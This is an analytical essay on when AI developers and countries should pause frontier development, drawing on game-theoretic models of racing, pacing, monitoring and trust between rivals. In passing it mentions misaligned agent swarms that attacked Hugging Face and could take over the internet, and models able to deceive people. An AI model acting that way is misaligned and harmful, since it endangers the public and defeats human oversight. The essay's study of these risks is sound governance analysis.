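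In this scenario, where the takeoff lasts 18 months, the best time for a leader acting alone to start a pause is the beginning of the takeoff. The leader can pause for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it spends that time on safety research, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. Most of the benefit comes from the research, since the chance falls only to 71 percent if the leader gives its compute to customers instead. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the best pause starts at month 14.8 and lowers the chance from 87 percent to 49 percent.

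These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends for everybody when one country finishes, perhaps because its AI can protect the world from the other's. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent with racing and 94 percent with the 12-month pause. The pause then helps much more if the follower also becomes safer. The chance after the pause would be 62 percent if the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, and 47 percent if the follower kept its slower research but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. So a developer that pauses has good reason to publish what it learns about safety, even for rivals that are about to overtake it.

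A developer that feels unable to give up any of its lead can take the extra compute for safety research from customers rather than from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), every new capability then still arrives on its original date, and the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. The company loses revenue, but it can't argue that doing more safety research would let a competitor take the lead.

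### Companies have less time than countries

The same mechanism applies to companies, since they also copy one another and copying also fades as the gap closes. But the twelve-month figure doesn't apply to them, because it depends on a follower with little research capacity of its own. In the calibration, the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's would be on 1.7 percent of its compute, whereas competing frontier companies are much closer to one another in research capacity.

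Gan also considers a follower that has as much compute as the leader, is six months behind and copies nothing. It catches up in 4.4 months rather than six because compute keeps growing, so the follower can repeat the leader's progress with more compute than the leader had. With a three-month lead, Gan's formula gives about 2.6 months. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that halted alone could probably stay ahead for weeks or a few months. Copying would shorten this. Slowing down is also harder when a rival has equal compute, because the leader would have to keep going at full speed to be sure of staying ahead.

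A company can gain some time by making itself harder to copy. In the two-country model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. Better security against theft would also slow copying, and a company can work on it during a pause.

Real pauses have also stopped much less than Gan's does. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic loses almost none of its lead in a delay that short, but the value of the six weeks then depends on what the company does to make this particular model safer.

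Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

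A 14-day wait is a milder version of using only older models for research, which raised global risk in Gan's simulation. But Gan's paper on a single lab sets the lag at 21 months, so the result is weak evidence about such a short wait.

### Stopping early or late

The same paper by Gan compares an early pause with a late one. A short pause is worth taking if

*mA* > *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the current model's monthly state hazard. At the start of the takeoff, if the freed compute goes to safety, *m* is 0.186, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is about 0.002. A one-month pause at that point lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 68. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff goes on, because less danger lies ahead and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. After month 16.7 of an 18-month takeoff, pausing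 does more harm than good.

Waiting might still be better for two main reasons. Researchers may learn more from stronger models, and what they learn from weak ones may not apply later. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause and no rival. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of the knowledge gained at the start is useless by the end, the best time is month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is negligible. If both are true, the best time is month 9.2, and the pause then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30. At that point, the leader is still less than a fifth of the way along the capability index.

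The AI Futures Project disagrees. It says "we care most about slowing down late into the intelligence explosion", because going too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Whether a later pause is better depends mainly on how much more safety work a strong model can do than a weak one. A threefold improvement hardly matters in Gan's scenario, but an AI that could do most of the safety research itself might be worth waiting for. The developer would have to be able to trust that AI, though, and keep it running during the pause, since withdrawing it to be safe would also mean losing its help.

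Compute also keeps growing during a pause, so a developer that resumes gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Gan finds that a year's pause at the start would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learned anything from it. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8. Both results assume that the danger of a step depends only on its size. If taking steps quickly makes them more dangerous, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

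Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents, deceive people to any significant extent or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

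He has a point about 2023, but the same argument could be used to put off a pause at any date, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. It needs to be paired with an estimate of when waiting becomes too dangerous, and by his own estimate that point is close. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. If he is right, the period when models are worth studying but can't yet do that much damage may last only about a year.

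An early slowdown can also have uses besides studying models. The AI Futures Project notes that it sets a precedent and gives institutions practice. The project also warns that if everyone plans to wait for a particular level of capability, the slowdown may never happen. The government might change its mind, or people might not agree that AI has reached that level until it has passed more dangerous ones. The project was discussing 2026, but these points would have applied in 2023 too.

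Lifland makes the opposite objection, that a year or two is too short. He thinks nobody is that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and that getting the risk very low would take many years. If he is right, a year could still be worth having, but it would not make the risks "very small", which is what Amodei thinks the right choices can achieve.

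### The lead over China

Amodei doesn't want to slow down by more than the American lead over China allows. In a September essay he wanted developers to gain time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and in November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial and says their task is largely to avoid squandering it. To protect the American lead, he asked Washington in the September essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. The Chinese government criticised the plan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

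The lead over China has little to do with whether one company should pause alone. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google DeepMind carried on, the United States would stay about as far ahead, and an American company would overtake Anthropic long before a Chinese one did. If every American developer stopped, the lead would limit how long they could wait. So a company that rejects a lone pause because of China is assuming that its American rivals would pause too, though it usually says they wouldn't.

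Even a national pause may be able to last longer than it seems. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. A leading US lab has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which gives the same figure. A country with this advantage could use its lead for safety work and still do research faster than its rival when it resumed.

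One of Gan's simulations supports this. The leader pauses for 36 months while the follower continues and overtakes it after a year. But once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy and slows down. The leader restarts and still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. A country that falls behind might suffer in the meantime if its rival can use a temporary lead, for instance in war. The leader also has to keep its advantage in compute during the pause, and it might not if export controls fail.

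Racing may not protect the lead. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or learn to copy them, and says American labs are not on track to keep out a state's spies. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a slowdown used to improve security could leave the US further ahead by the time AI surpasses humans. It also points out that China would slow down too if it had less to copy.

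In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control it. His question matters because a country gains little from building such AI first if it then loses control of it.

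Lifland accepts that the American lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion to Amodei's. He thinks the lead is too short to make superintelligent AI safe, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. The main benefit of waiting, under this plan, is the chance that China will agree to stop.

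## When would a rival slow down in response?

The break-even formula requires an estimate of *s*, the chance that rivals match a pause. Game theorists try to work it out from what each rival stands to gain or lose, and most people start, as Axios did, from the idea that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. RAND, a policy research organisation, used the same term in the title of a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so *s* would be close to zero.

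### Two games that look alike

An essay from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is small. In its model, two sides each decide whether to race towards superintelligent AI or to pause. If both pause, nothing changes. If only one races, it either builds an AI it controls and uses it to take something from the other side, or it loses control, which is a catastrophe for both. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI matters.

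Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 10, losing costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 90. If the winner has a 5 percent chance of losing control, the expected payoffs are these, with A's first in each cell:

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A does better by racing if B pauses (5 instead of 0) and also if B races (−4.5 instead of −14). The same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get −4.5, although each would get 0 if both paused.

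Now raise the chance of losing control to 20 percent and change nothing else:

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A now does better by pausing if B pauses, but still does better by racing if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both pausing and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Both sides prefer pausing together, and neither has a reason to break a pause it trusts the other to keep.

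The game changes from one type to the other when the chance of catastrophe passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the cost of a catastrophe. This threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence can't work unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". He would be right only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good. One reader objected that this may be roughly true for some leaders, who may expect superintelligent AI to save them from ageing and death.

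Ash also worried about how bad losing would be. In this model, the harm from losing doesn't affect where the game changes, but it does affect how much A must trust B to pause. With the payoffs in the second table, A should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above 44 percent. If the harm from losing were 30 instead of 10, that threshold would be 62 percent.

In both tables, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe is just as likely with one racer as with two. A side that pauses while the other races therefore does worse than if it had raced. If each AI instead carried its own independent 20 percent risk, two racers would face a 36 percent chance of catastrophe and expect −32.4 each, while a side that paused alone would still expect −26. Each side would then pause whatever the other did. The essay's author conceded in reply to a comment that this could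 happen if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Whether a rival will join a pause therefore depends partly on the same assumption that determined whether a lone pause makes the world safer.

In the two-state game of Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to race is strongest when the states are neck and neck. A mutual pause is easier to keep when there is less to gain from winning. American AI companies are close rivals in an enormous market, and both facts make a mutual pause harder for them to keep.

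### Restraint between firms that care only about profit

A government may well consider a catastrophe many times worse than winning is good, but a company that cares only about profit can't, because it has only its future profits to lose. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two such companies could still slow down without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each firm picks a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g*, somewhere between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard that tends to grow with the distance,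 and a disaster ends the profits of both for good. Until then, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂)

where *A*₁ is its own capability and *A*₂ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing. Firms that race go at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, firms advance at speed *g* while they are level with each other and with safety, which keeps the danger at zero. If one gets ahead, the other races until it catches up, and the leader works out when it is best to wait.

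The hazard grows during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with a single figure, the effective hazard. For a race that starts level with safety, this is the constant hazard that would make the race worth as much to a firm as the growing hazard does. It determines which behaviour can be an equilibrium. The last column uses their example, where α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | In the example |
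| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, each firm does better when both race than when both pace. Racing guarantees a firm that payoff whatever its rival does, so joint pacing can't last.

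The upper cutoff is the growth that a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival races. This is more than it gives up when both slow down, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. When the hazard lies between the cutoffs, slowing down is worthwhile for a firm only if its rival does too. Gan finds a similar pair of equilibria for two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where a mutual pause can hold but mutual racing is also possible.

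#### A slowdown that nobody joins

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader has a capability of 0.20, equal to safety, and the follower has 0.10. Both discount future profits at a rate of 3. If the leader races from the start, its future is worth 0.3448 times its current profit rate.

Suppose the leader slows to speed 1/2 while its rival races. The follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader faces no danger and its profit stays flat, because its own progress adds as much as its rival's takes away. This safe period is worth 0.1504. The leader then starts racing, level with its rival. That is again worth 0.3448, but it is multiplied by a discount factor of 0.5488 because it comes later. The total is 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448, or 0.3396, which is less than the leader would get by racing from the start.

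The leader has used its whole lead to delay the same race briefly. If the follower instead joins the leader in pacing once they are level, the future from then on is worth 0.4 rather than 0.3448, and the total is 0.3699.

The next table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher hazard, using the same formulas.

| Effective hazard | Leader races from the start | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace |
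| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.3890 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.1 | 0.3226 | 0.3274 | 0.3699 |

At 1.1, above the upper cutoff, the leading firm gains from slowing down even though its rival never does, because the race has become so dangerous that a short period of safety is worth more than the lead. This holds only while the firm is ahead. The hazard depends on the more capable firm, so once the rival has caught up, slowing down further would give the rival the lead without making anyone safer.

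At 0.9, the leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. It gains about 7 percent if the rival joins in and loses 1.5 percent if it doesn't, so trying is worthwhile if the rival's chance of joining is above 17 percent. This is close to the one in six from the break-even formula, but the match is a coincidence. The company here cares about safety only as far as it affects profit.

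#### How the threat of a race keeps the peace

Two firms that are already pacing can keep each other pacing by threatening to race. Fudenberg and Koh describe a grim trigger, a plan in which both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. In the example, each firm can expect 0.4 from pacing and only 0.3448 from breaking away, if its rival sees the break and reacts at once.

A threat like this works only if the firm would carry it out. Between the cutoffs it would, because a firm facing a rival that always races does best by racing too, which is also why the lone slowdown failed. Fudenberg and Koh show that the plan works with many other profit functions, as long as joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing and the hazard stays below a ceiling.

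Pacing has to begin before capabilities get too far ahead of safety. A firm that stops once its capabilities are already ahead must wait for safety to catch up, and its existing models remain dangerous during the wait. When the gap is too large, both firms do better to keep racing than to wait. If this is right, a rival is more likely to join a pause that starts before the gap grows large.

More danger, more patience and faster safety progress all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. If *g* were 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

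#### What the model assumes

Some of the model's simplifications make restraint look harder than it may be. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would slow down more readily if they cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. In the model, safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, whereas a real developer can use a pause for safety research.

Other assumptions make restraint look easier. If a firm that slows down can return to full speed at any moment and see at once what its rival is doing, it risks little by trying. Restraint is harder when progress is hidden or a pause is difficult to reverse.

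Both firms also know the hazard, so they agree about it. If instead one firm thought the effective hazard was 0.9 and the other thought it was 0.3, the second would race even if it were sure that the first would pace forever. To get a response, the first firm would have to change its rival's mind about the danger, so evidence of what its own models did might achieve more than the pause.

Finally, there are only two firms, and the AI industry has more.

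### How much of the race is for the prize?

Models with any number of competitors go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, so caution slows a team down. The chance that this AI is safe equals the safety level its team chose.

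If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity. Enmity is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams face an 80 percent chance. Halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces the two-team risk to zero.

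If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The more capable team then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the lead is often small.

Each team in this model chooses once, so it can't reward or punish what another team does. Fudenberg and Koh add time, so a firm can respond to its rival's restraint by holding back too. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing to a rival. They attribute the outcomes in which both states would pause if they trusted each other to this change and to a simple choice between racing and pausing.

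In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms put more of their resources into speed and less into safety as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain why some company leaders warn about AI and keep building it.

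The same article gives the most encouraging account of how rivals respond. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. In the paper's model, three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its business and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize, relative to that rival's, by 2.5.

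The illustrative scenario comes from Gan's other papers, where racing at full speed means an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share that was best for the three labs together, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, because it offsets receiving the rewards a month later. A racing lab requires about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 offsets the later rewards, 0.005 is needed because the lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 0.075 makes up for its lower chance of winning the prize.

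In Gan's calculation, removing the link between speed and the prize would cut the risk from 75 percent to 12, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each lab is first made to count all the hazard it adds, removing this link accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent when the risk at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75.

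These percentages are a less reliable guide to real companies than they seem. Gan set the attraction of the prize to whatever strength would make labs race at the assumed speed, rather than measuring it. This counts any other reason for racing, such as pressure from investors, as part of the contest. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs would race at least this fast even without a contest. A rival whose leaders believe the risk is that low might carry on at full speed even if all its competitors stopped.

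#### A partial response

Gan then holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two adjust. Before the slowdown, each lab's research share is 50 percent and the risk is 75 percent. All the figures are illustrative.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Research share its rivals choose | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three slow as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
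| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down only a little. A lab that almost stops its research achieves only 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Most of that comes from the lab's own restraint, because in this model each lab adds its own danger. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent. Their response lowers it by another 4 percentage points.

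Rivals might not respond to a smaller slowdown, or might even speed up. When one lab holds back, its rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But they are also in a closer contest with each other, so a head start is worth more to them. Gan finds that with three labs, rivals also slow down in response to a slight slowdown only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab would keep anyway. In the scenario it is worth exactly three times as much, so they don't react. With two labs, the rival always slows down, and with four, the prize has to be worth more than eight times that business.

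The labs in Gan's model also fix one research share for the whole takeoff. They can't wait to see whether a rival slows down too, or threaten to speed up if it doesn't, which is how firms restrain each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Real companies can do both, so they may respond more strongly than the table suggests.

Rivals also respond to safety progress, by speeding up. Making safety research 25 percent more productive at every lab would cut the risk from 75 percent to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed. But racing labs respond to the lower danger by devoting 61 percent of their compute to capability research instead of 50 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. A pausing developer that publishes its safety findings should expect its rivals to use some of the benefit to go faster. In Gan's calculations, this cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit, so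 publishing is still worthwhile.

The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord may lower the risk but won't slow the race, since each lab still gains as much by going faster.

In the model, the race would slow if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear in full the danger its research added to. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

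### How rivals have behaved

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' willingness to choose unsafe development depended on their opponent's earlier choices and on who was ahead. Unsafe choices gave those who were behind a chance to catch up, and some participants kept making them even when the risk to themselves was high. If so, a leader that slows down may make a trailing rival less inclined to take risks, but may be tempted to take them itself if the rival overtakes it. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they only suggest how a company's board might act.

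The public statements of AI leaders fit both payoff tables, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. When the heads of four companies supported a slower pace on the same day in September 2026, they showed at most that they would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, which is true in both games. The games differ in whether a company would keep racing after its rivals had stopped. Hassabis came closest to addressing that when he gave conditional support for a pause at Davos. His statement is consistent with a stag hunt, but statements like it are not binding.

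Anthropic did not change its position on pausing after OpenAI's partial halt in August 2026. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the two firms share a single hazard, but Anthropic was claiming that its own was lower. A company that believes this may see no reason to pause when a rival does.

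Anthropic's delay to pre-training came three months later, long after OpenAI's two-week halt had ended, so it is hard to count as a matching pause. OpenAI also had its staff to consider. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. None of these models includes this kind of benefit, which a company can get whether or not its rivals follow.

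One case isn't enough to determine how large *s* is, and this one was a poor test. OpenAI had stopped only part of its work and hadn't asked anyone to join it, and rivals had only two weeks to respond.

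## What if a pause is permanent, hard to see or not trusted?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that a firm that slows down can return to full speed at any moment, and that each firm sees at once what the other is doing. In practice, a company that stops for long may lose researchers and customers and never catch up, and its rivals may take months to learn what it is doing in private. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start with the extreme case in which a firm that stops can never restart. They then consider cases where rivals find out late what the other firm is doing, or doubt that it would ever stop.

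### When stopping is final

Two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop. Progress affects profits as it does in the pacing model, and a disaster again ends all profits permanently. While either firm is still developing, both face a hazard that depends on the more advanced technology and stays the same or rises as that technology improves. Once both have stopped, the hazard ends and they keep earning from what they have built. All the hazard is therefore step hazard, and existing models are safe to run.

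Suppose that one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. A little more progress would raise its profit permanently by some percentage, but it might also bring on a disaster that costs it everything. It should stop as soon as

proportional gain in profit from advancing ≤ hazard

If profit is exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂), as in the pacing model, the left side is α. With α = 0.5, the firm stops when the hazard reaches 0.5 per unit of time.

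Suppose that both firms are still developing when the hazard reaches 0.5. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this, make the calculation above and stop too, so it can end the danger immediately by stopping. Continuing would be a mistake even if the rival had stopped, and it is worse if the rival is still advancing. So neither firm goes any further. With more than two firms, the last one still developing would stop by itself. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first.

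Before that point, stopping alone may achieve nothing. With this profit function, the remaining firm continues until the hazard reaches 0.5 whatever its rival does, so the technology gets just as far. Both firms would do better to stop together when the hazard reaches α − β, because joint progress raises each firm's profit by only that much. If β is 0.25, they would prefer to stop at a hazard of 0.25, but competition leads them to continue to 0.5. If progress is worth more against a strong rival than a weak one, one firm's early stop makes the remaining firm stop somewhat sooner.

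The argument also depends on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh consider what changes if a technology stays dangerous after everyone has stopped. A firm then stops when

α ≤ λ′ / (*r* + λ)

where λ is the current hazard, λ′ is how fast it rises with further progress, and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. Suppose *r* is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.3. If the current hazard is 0.2, the right side is 1 and the firm stops. If the current hazard is 1, the right side is only 0.27 and the firm continues, because it already expects to lose everything soon and has little left to protect. A rival may therefore be harder to persuade once dangerous models are already in use, which is another reason to pause early.

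Permanence also helps. If a firm could restart, its rival couldn't treat a stop as final, and threats to resume could keep the race going past the point where both would otherwise have stopped. Similar threats can also enforce an earlier stop, as the grim trigger does in the pacing model. OpenAI's two-week halt was reversible, so we can't use the reassuring result about permanent stops to judge how its rivals should have responded.

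### When rivals find out late

Suppose next that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped earns less and less because its rival is still advancing, and it remains exposed to the disaster its rival might cause.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the numbers are illustrative: α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is constant at 1. With these numbers, both firms should already have stopped. Each firm's future is worth 10 times its current profit rate if both stop at once, and 1.18 times if both race until disaster strikes. The table applies their formulas to a firm that stops first, and to one that keeps going after its rival has stopped, until the news arrives.

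| Average delay before the news arrives | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 0.5 | 6.27 | 8.08 |

With an average delay of 20, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. If each firm expects the other to race until it hears news, neither will stop, and a disaster is certain. This can happen whenever the average delay is longer than 15. The firms could still stop together if each were confident that the other would stop at the same moment.

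With a shorter delay in learning that a rival has paused, one firm always stops eventually. But each would rather stop second, because the second firm advances while its rival stands still. Both therefore hold out for a while, and the technology goes further than it would if each could immediately see the other pause. Shortening the delay reduces the gain from holding out, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

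A limit of 15 on the average delay is lenient. At that limit, with a hazard of 1, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of hearing the news before a disaster happens. Stopping first is still worth trying because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as the race. If the hazard were barely above 0.5, the average delay would have to be under 5.

### When a rival might never stop

When Hassabis gave his conditional support for a pause at Davos, Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If a company doubts that its rivals will stop, getting news faster can't completely solve that problem.

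Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt by assuming that each firm is either rational or a type that never stops. They call the second type crazy, but a company whose leaders believed the danger was negligible would behave the same way. Trust is the chance that the rival is rational. Firms can cooperate by stopping together at a moment both expect, or by one stopping first and hoping the other follows.

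In the same example with an average delay of 2.5, both firms always race to disaster if trust is below 8 percent, because if one stopped, the other would be too likely to keep racing. Between 8 and 21 percent, rational firms can stop together, but neither will stop first, and racing forever is also an equilibrium. Above 21 percent, a firm gains by stopping first if it thinks its rival will otherwise race forever. This limits the chance that two rational firms both race to the end. The limit is close to 100 percent when trust is 21 percent, and falls to 25 percent when the odds that the rival is rational are twice as high.

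The trust needed is this low only because the hazard in the example is so high. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, firms would need 41 percent trust to stop together and 44 percent to stop first.

Faster news can do harm before it helps. If trust is 8.3 percent, stopping together at an agreed moment is worth 1.51, however long news takes, and racing forever is worth 1.18. The table gives the value of the alternatives.

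| Average delay | Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped | Stopping first | What rational firms can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 1.49 | 0.92 | Stop together, or race forever |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Only race forever |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.20 | One can stop first and the other follow |

With a delay of 2.5 in noticing that a rival has stopped, waiting for proof is slightly worse than stopping on the agreed day. With a delay of 1, waiting is better, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. With a delay of 0.5, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. Even then, the firms are only just inside the zone of high trust, and the probability that two rational firms race to the end could still be up to 90 percent.

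Companies that plan to pause on the same day should be careful with limited monitoring, which may tempt each of them to check on the others before it stops. Good monitoring makes it safer to stop first. But even if every stop were visible immediately, the firms in this example would need about 5 percent trust before any of them would stop.

### Stopping releases while training continues

Companies can usually see what their rivals have released, but not what those rivals are training. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this to the pacing model by assuming that a new internal model becomes visible, and starts to earn money, only after a fixed lag *L*.

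A firm that is supposed to be pacing can race in secret for a time *L* before its rival notices. Since pacing firms advance at speed *g* and racing firms at speed 1, the secret racer gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival will race too once it finds out, but both firms will then advance at speed 1, so the lead is permanent.

When the danger is low enough that only racing is an equilibrium, transparency doesn't help. When it is high enough to rule out racing in the basic model, pacing can survive any lag before a rival responds, because racing wouldn't benefit a firm even if its rival never responded. Between these levels, the threat of a race keeps firms pacing, so pacing survives only if the lag is below a critical length.

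In the earlier example, α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and the discount rate is 3. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, the critical lag is about 0.61, which is long enough for a racing firm to more than triple its profits if its rival stands still. Pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm, while racing in secret is worth 0.377 if the lag is 0.25, 0.395 if it is 0.5, and 0.410 if it is 1. If the lag is longer than the critical value, each firm does better to cheat, and joint pacing collapses.

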